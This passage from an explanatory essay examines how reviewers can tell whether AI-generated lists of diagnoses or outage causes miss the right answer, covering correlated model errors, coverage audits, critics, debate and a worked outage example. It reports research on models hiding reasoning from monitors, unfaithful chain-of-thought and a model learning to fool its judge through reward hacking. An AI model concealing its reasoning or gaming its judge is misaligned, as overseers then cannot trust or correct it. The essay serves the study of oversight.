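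On exam questions about Colombian law, models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but the questions supplied the options, so this figure doesn't measure whether the models could have generated the right answer themselves. On questions with four options, at least one of 15 people guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time.

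A reviewer can't rely on a model's confidence to tell whether a list is complete. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), all four models tested were wrong on six of 46 difficult science questions, and the GPT and Claude models tended to be confident in the wrong answers they shared. The sample is small, and the paper treats this comparison as exploratory.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the chance that two models make the same error. If their error rates are $q_1$ and $q_2$ and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, then

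$$P(\text{both err})=q_1q_2+\rho\sqrt{q_1(1-q_1)\,q_2(1-q_2)}$$

The formula also applies to omissions. Suppose each of two generators leaves the right answer off its list 40% of the time. If their omissions are independent, both lists lack it in 16% of cases, so the combined list contains it in 84%, which is its coverage. If the omissions have a correlation of 0.36, both lists lack it in 25% of cases, and coverage falls to 75%. At a correlation of 0.26, coverage is 78%.

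Those two correlations come from the paper's experiment, in which 15 open models judged whether statements were true. Simple classifiers read the verdicts from the models' internal activations. The correlation was 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. Pairing models from different families did little to reduce shared errors. Same-family pairs jointly accepted 9.8% of false statements, and mixed pairs jointly accepted 8.9%. With another type of classifier, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. Each model's accuracy mattered more than its family, so a reviewer shouldn't choose a much weaker second model just because another company made it.

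Gorbett and colleagues can also prove that two models share some errors without knowing the right answers. They ask both models about a statement and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both statements, both must be wrong about the same one. A reviewer could similarly ask a model, in separate conversations, whether the true cause is on the list and whether it is missing from the list. If the model said yes to both, its answers would be unreliable. But a model that answered both questions wrongly would pass this check, and consistent errors made up a large share of the errors in the experiment.

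These studies measure shared wrong answers, which isn't quite the same as leaving out the same right one. The hivemind experiment is closer to generated lists and suggests a similar problem, since ten models' answers contained only about three or four distinct hypotheses. Low overlap between two lists of valid, properly matched options is therefore a good sign that more remain, but high overlap is weak evidence that the lists are complete, particularly when both come from language models. A better second list might come from a specialist who writes it before seeing the first, or from a search of similar past cases.

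### Auditing the generator

An audit measures coverage directly, without relying on a second list. A hospital could do it like this:

1. Collect past cases in which doctors later confirmed the diagnosis, without relying on the system's own lists.
2. Remove everything that doctors learned after the point at which the system would normally write its list.
3. Run the system with its usual model, instructions and list length.
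4. Have someone who knows the diagnosis record whether the list contains it, using rules fixed in advance for synonyms and for answers that are too general.

The share of lists that contain the right diagnosis is an estimate of coverage. If that share is 60%, a calibrated confidence of 0.90 within the list becomes 0.54 overall, as in the opening example.

The answers to the audit's cases must not be in the model's training data. Suppose the model had memorised 20 of 100 cases and always listed the right diagnosis for those, but did so for only half of the other 80. The audit would measure a coverage of 60%, although coverage on new cases would be 50%. Using unpublished records, or cases that doctors resolved after the model's training ended, reduces this risk. Published case reports, such as the 392 on which GPT-4's lists had a coverage of 86.7%, are more likely to have been in the training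 data.

Invented patients are another way to avoid memorisation, but they may be too typical of their diseases. Software engineers once used a similar method, planting known defects in programs to see what share testers would find. Briand and colleagues cite the objection that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones.

The sampling error is easy to calculate. For a measured coverage $c$ on $n$ independent cases, the 95% margin is about

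$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{c(1-c)}{n}}$$

With a coverage of 60% on 100 cases, the margin of error is 9.6 percentage points. True coverage could reasonably be anywhere from about 50% to 70%, which puts the corrected confidence between 0.45 and 0.63. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 1,000 cases. Even a perfect score on 100 cases leaves some doubt, because a system that omits the right answer 3% of the time would still score perfectly about 5% of the time.

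Average coverage can hide differences between cases, so a careful audit would also measure coverage separately at different levels of confidence. But splitting 100 cases into four equal groups leaves 25 in each, and at 60% coverage each group's margin of error is 19 points.

Auditing more cases of one kind doesn't show how the system handles another kind. Suppose 80% of the audited patients had common diseases, with 70% coverage, and the other 20% had rare ones, with 20% coverage. Overall coverage is 60%, but at a specialist clinic where half the patients have rare diseases, it would be 45%. The clinic can make this adjustment because the audit included both groups, but the audit provides no rate for a disease that appeared later.

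In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) tried to correct their estimates of remaining defects using the method's errors on other inspections. But they found theoretical limits to this approach, which their data confirmed.

Like a benchmark, an audit includes only cases that somebody eventually solved, so its rate is probably too high for unsolved cases. The audit can also become outdated if the model or the instructions change.

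### Does written reasoning show what a model considered?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a reviewer might search that text for missing options. A mention of thyroid disease would show that the system produced the right option and then dropped it. But the lack of a mention wouldn't show that the model never considered the disease, as with Claude and the option of stopping.

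Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that a model's written reasoning is often an unreliable account of how it reached its answer. In one experiment they describe, researchers added a suggested answer to a question. Models usually chose it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models are now old, and Barez and colleagues note an objection that such tests can overstate the problem. They expect reasoning to record only the factors critical to the answer, not every internal step, so even reasoning that met this standard could omit an option the model briefly considered and dropped.

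A reviewer can conclude more from an option's absence when the model writes down more of the options it considers. Suppose there is initially a 50% chance that the model considered thyroid disease, and the reviewer finds no mention of it. If the model writes down every option it considers, the chance falls to zero. If it writes down 70% of them, the chance falls to 23%, and if it writes down only a quarter, the chance falls to 43%.

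An option's absence from a model's written reasoning is becoming weaker evidence that the model never considered it. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes a design in which a model feeds its internal state back into itself instead of turning each step into text. In principle, one such state can represent several possible next steps at once, none of which a reader would see. Ordinary models can also do a lot of work without writing it down. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

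For the immediate review, it may not matter whether the model considered a missing option, because the list lacks it either way. The model's written reasoning can still be useful even if it's incomplete. If an option appears in the reasoning but not in the final list, the reviewer can put it back and test it against the findings that the listed options don't explain.

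## How a reviewer can find the option nobody proposed

A reviewer can be sure that a list is incomplete without knowing what to add. The easiest way to find new options is to ask another model to criticise the list.

### Critics that look for omissions

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained a model to criticise summaries of one aspect of a longer text, such as a story's setting. Most of its criticisms were about something the summary had left out. In one example, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the criticism is that it should mention that the setting is a video game. Writers also hid flaws in some summaries. People found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with the model's criticisms and 27% without them.

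Later experiments measured omissions separately, and models did much worse on them than on other errors. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, took accurate notes of medical consultations, removed a fact from some copies, and added or altered content in others. They measured how often a model acting as judge scored the flawed copy below the original. Eight versions of the judge did so 79% to 94% of the time when content was added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing, where guessing would give 50%. Rewording the instructions and combining several verdicts helped little.

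One likely reason is that missing text gives a model nothing to examine. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that models detected removed passages much more often when a placeholder marked each gap, but a reviewer can't insert placeholders without knowing where the gaps are. Fox and colleagues instead had the judge list the facts in the consultation transcript and check the note for each one. With a single prompt of this kind, the judge flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission and 6.2% of notes without one. A flag is therefore much more informative than the absence of one. If 40% of notes omit something, a flag raises the probability that a given note does to 80%, but the absence of a flag lowers it only to 31%.

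A missing diagnosis is harder to find than a missing fact because the patient's notes don't contain it. A reviewer can still discover that one is missing by asking which proposed diagnosis explains each finding, but someone then has to think of the missing diagnosis.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to that last step by asking models to correct lists of synonyms, some with two wrong entries added and others with two right ones removed. Two small Qwen models caught 71% and 86% of the wrong entries but restored only 10% and 15% of the missing ones. A larger Qwen model restored 37.5%, but it also suggested an average of 5.5 unsupported additions to lists that were already complete. On an easier task, where the prompt contained a simple rule and all 15 words it might apply to, GPT-5.1 caught omissions 64% of the time but also proposed additions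 to 54% of complete lists.

The gap between catching omissions and catching other errors may be smaller for human critics. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. That study used a different task, and a reviewer with the same success rate would still miss most omissions.

### Debates over two answers

Debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two models argue for opposing answers, and a person or weaker model decides who is right. Each side gains by exposing the other's mistakes, which might help reveal that an answer is missing. Most experiments don't test this, because they give the judge two answers, one of which is right.

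In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) paired true and false statements about little-known technologies. Human judges picked the true one 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. When a single adviser argued for one statement, accuracy didn't improve. Model judges had mixed results. The experiment is good evidence that debate helps people choose between two answers, but if both statements had been false, the judges would have had to choose a false one.

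In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the two models work together to look for the point that would settle their disagreement. Each can then keep its answer or adopt the other's. Judges were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% in standard debate. The study considers only questions where one of the two initial answers is right. It uses the term "agreement trap" for cases where both models settle on the wrong one. If both initial answers were wrong, every agreement would be a trap, because these rules don't let either model move to a third answer.

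Some versions of debate are more open. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), one debater argues for the answer it would have chosen itself, though the opponent still defends the other of two options. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removes the options altogether. One model writes a program or solves a puzzle, and a critic says whether it agrees. Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts for three of five pairs of models, compared with showing the judge only the first model's case. For those three pairs, the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Further rounds of argument after the first critique made no measurable difference.

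Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used a similar format to train a Gemini model on mathematics problems. Training with a critic raised the model's best accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, and the model learned to fool the judge more slowly. The critic may have improved the generator itself, which is a different benefit from adding the options missing from a particular list.

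In both open formats, a critic can get a wrong answer rejected without supplying a right one. Debate therefore seems more useful for prompting another search than for finding the missing option. To test whether debate can find that option, researchers would have to measure how often the right answer comes up when both sides start out wrong, which none of these experiments did.

### Proposing before reading

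People can add options too, but a model's list may narrow what they think of. In *Timing Matters* (2025), 60 writers collected ideas with a language model's help. Those who used the model from the start wrote 3.9 ideas on average, and those who first worked alone wrote 5.6, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.063). The clearer result was that those who first worked alone had ideas less similar to the model's, though their ideas were not significantly more diverse.

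Design experiments have had mixed results on whether AI narrows people's thinking. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026), a review, describes one in which AI-generated images led people to produce fewer and less varied ideas, and another in which generative AI made people less fixated on their first ideas. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) reports that people in the first experiment often imitated the AI images, and that their designs were less varied than those of people who used an image search or no help. The 2026 review suggests that complete, fluent or very concrete AI content can become a strong anchor. A list of diagnoses with reasons and probabilities has all three qualities, so it could anchor a reviewer.

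In medicine, though, reading the AI's assessment first did no harm overall. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 doctors to see an AI's assessment of a case either before or after writing their own. Doctors who saw the AI's assessment first scored 85% and those who wrote first scored 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Without AI, doctors scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's assessment first scored significantly higher than those who wrote first, by 8.9 points.

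This makes sense if the AI is usually better than the doctor, and it scored 87% on its own. But the score covered the quality of the reasoning, the final diagnosis and the next steps, so it doesn't show which order produced more complete lists. A reviewer who wants the best answer to a typical case may do well to read the AI's answer first. But someone checking for omissions has a reason to write their own list first, because a list written without seeing the AI's is a separate source to compare it with.

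A person's answers can also anchor the AI. Doctors who wrote their answers first pasted them into the AI along with the case. The AI had instructions to analyse the case before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that it didn't. The reviewer should therefore keep the two lists apart until both are finished.

### Checklists and competing hypotheses

A hazard checklist lists kinds of failure that a reviewer must consider even if nothing points to them. It can remind reviewers of options they know but forget, though only those its writers thought of. It is more useful if it comes from a source other than the model under review. One of Fox and colleagues' judges generated its own checklist of about 25 items for each consultation. It scored 65% on omissions, barely above the best ordinary judge, and only 74% on other errors. A checklist based on past incidents would at least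 contain information that the model might not have used. However, the fault-tree experiments suggest that naming a cause can make it seem more likely.

Intelligence analysts use a more elaborate method called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). They list the possible explanations, compare each piece of evidence with each explanation in a table, and look mainly for evidence that counts against an explanation. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, which describes the eight-step procedure, calls it "surprisingly effective" and recommends it for controversial questions because it leaves a record of what the analyst considered.

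Controlled trials don't support the first claim. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami) compared analysts who had just trained in ACH with untrained analysts from the same cohort. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but its probabilities were slightly less accurate and less coherent. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) further analysed data from the experiment's 50 analysts and found that those using ACH were less likely to consider how common each possibility was to begin with. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) tested 227 people with less reliable evidence and again found no advantage for ACH.

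These trials don't show whether ACH helps people think of new hypotheses, because participants assigned probabilities to hypotheses that the experimenters had supplied. A defender of ACH could fairly say that the trials tested the wrong step, but that still leaves no evidence that the method helps with the step that matters here. The table compares only the explanations already in it, however carefully the analyst fills it in.

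*Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on models as well. Fifteen models proposed hypotheses about unexplained events and findings, with and without 12 techniques that included ACH and brainstorming. A judging model compared the results, partly on the breadth of the hypotheses. The techniques raised one model's rating by 88 points and lowered another's by almost 60, and stronger models did not consistently benefit more or less. One failure the paper identifies is "candidate compression", which would hinder a reviewer looking for missing options.

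### Asking a model for something different

A model may also produce new options if the prompt asks for them. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) analysed about 1.1 million poems from 16 open models. It concludes that models can write varied poems but tend not to, and recommends asking explicitly for unique content. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) lists other methods, including putting random text in the prompt and asking in several languages.

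*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a popular technique called verbalized sampling, in which the prompt asks for several answers with a probability for each, and a program then picks among them at random. This gives less likely answers a chance to appear. But the stated probabilities may matter less than the request for several answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the technique with simply asking for all the answers to a question. The table shows the average percentage of right answers each method found on a set of simple questions.

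| Model and prompt | Up to 10 answers | Up to 50 | Up to 100 | Up to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, all answers | 48.0 | 88.6 | 92.4 | 96.5 |
| Llama 8B, verbalized sampling | 48.0 | 89.8 | 93.8 | 97.8 |
| GPT-4o, all answers | 48.2 | 89.8 | 92.8 | 94.1 |
| GPT-4o, verbalized sampling | 46.6 | 84.3 | 87.2 | 92.2 |

A reviewer could therefore begin by asking for 50 options instead of three. On harder questions, many of the extra options will be wrong, and *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) warns that diversity is a misleading measure when much of the output is poor. Chen and colleagues measured this cost by combining ten varied lists from the same model. For their 7-billion-parameter model, the share of right entries found rose from 34% to 55%, but the share of listed entries that were right fell from 19% to 10%. If there were ten right entries to find, the model would go from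 about 3 right and 15 wrong to about 5 right and 49 wrong. Having the same model filter the combined list removed some right entries too, and the result was no better overall than the original list. (The scores match the paper's synonym task, although the caption names a different one. If they do come from that task, some of the "wrong" entries may be real synonyms that the dictionary lacks.)

When a rule defines the options, a much better method is to have the model write the rule as a short program and run it. Given a list of words and a rule such as "contains a double letter", small models often failed to list all the words that fit. They could write the program almost perfectly, though, and it then found the words. Turning on reasoning also nearly solved the problem for GPT-5.1.

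The same idea could help with some diagnoses. For one of Riddell and colleagues' cloud systems, a program could list all 50 combinations of location and fault type and have the model assess each one. The list would cover any case with one fault of a known type. The model would then have to reject 49 wrong options, but this would replace the missing-option problem with a ranking problem, which further tests can at least address.

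### A review of one outage

At 2 p.m., customers of an online shop start having trouble paying. An AI agent reads the application logs and lists three possible causes, with its confidence in each: a corrupted database (0.80), an overloaded server (0.15) and a bug in the checkout program (0.05). It recommends restoring last night's backup, which would permanently erase $100,000 of today's orders. The outage costs $1,000 a minute.

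The team has checked the agent's lists from earlier outages, and 70% of them contained the real cause. If the agent's confidence is otherwise well calibrated, the probability of a corrupted database is 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56, and the probability of "other" is 0.30. Before the outage, the team set a rule that nobody may make an irreversible fix without further investigation if "other" is above 0.10 or if an important finding has no explanation.

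| Step | Cost | Result | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer writes down causes before opening the agent's list | 5 minutes, or $5,000 | Adds a recent software release and a full disk | Causes the reviewer doesn't know or forgets under pressure |
| A second model reads the network records, without the agent's logs or list | Computing, and access arranged in advance, but no extra delay | Adds a faulty network link | Causes that leave no trace in those records, and blind spots the two models share |
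| The reviewer tests the added causes and compares every cause with the findings | 5 minutes, or $5,000 | Rules out all three additions and finds that nothing on the list fits | A wrong cause that happens to fit |
| "Other" triggers an investigation | 10 minutes, or $10,000 | An engineer tries to connect to the database by hand and gets an error saying that a security certificate expired at 2 p.m. | A fault that comes and goes, and is absent during the test |

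In the third step, the reviewer notices that the server's load is normal, which makes overload less likely. Existing connections to the database still work, but every new one fails. Corrupted data or a checkout bug should affect both old and new connections. A certificate problem explains why only new ones fail, because computers check the certificate when they open a connection.

Neither the models nor the reviewer had suggested that a certificate had expired. The engineer found this out because the rule allowed for an investigation when the answer was "none of these", much as KnowNo's extra option can lead a robot to ask for help. Restoring the backup would have erased the orders and left the certificate expired.

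The review still isn't free when the agent is right. It costs $20,000 in every outage of this kind, whereas restoring the backup at once would needlessly erase $100,000 of orders in 44% of them, for an average loss of $44,000. The review pays for itself if it prevents at least 45% of the mistaken restorations. More generally, it is worth doing first when

$$w\,q\,L>s$$

where $w$ is the probability that the proposed fix is wrong, $q$ is the chance that the review would reveal this in time, $L$ is the loss from applying a wrong fix and $s$ is the cost of the review.

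### When to act before the search is finished

Now suppose the team could switch the shop to a standby database in five minutes and switch back if that didn't help. A failed attempt would cost $5,000. Even if the switch had the same 44% chance of failing and the review always predicted failure correctly, reviewing first would cost $20,000 and save an average of 0.44 × $5,000 = $2,200. The team should therefore try the switch at once, without a review.

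A reversible action can also help when nobody has listed the real cause. If the standby has its own valid certificate, switching to it will restore payments even if nobody has thought of certificates, and the team can look for the cause without losing $1,000 a minute. If the standby uses the same expired certificate, the switch will fail, but the team will learn that the problem isn't confined to the main database.

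Searching longer makes more sense when every available action is hard to undo and waiting would do little harm. But a patient who is getting worse may suffer permanent harm while doctors look for a fourth diagnosis, so a treatment that is safe for several possible diseases can be better than another test.

An action can also be less reversible than it seems. Restarting a server can erase the evidence an engineer needs, so the team should copy the logs first. The standby database would collect new orders while in use, so the team could switch back safely only if it could copy those orders to the main database. The team should test that copying process before it needs to rely on it.
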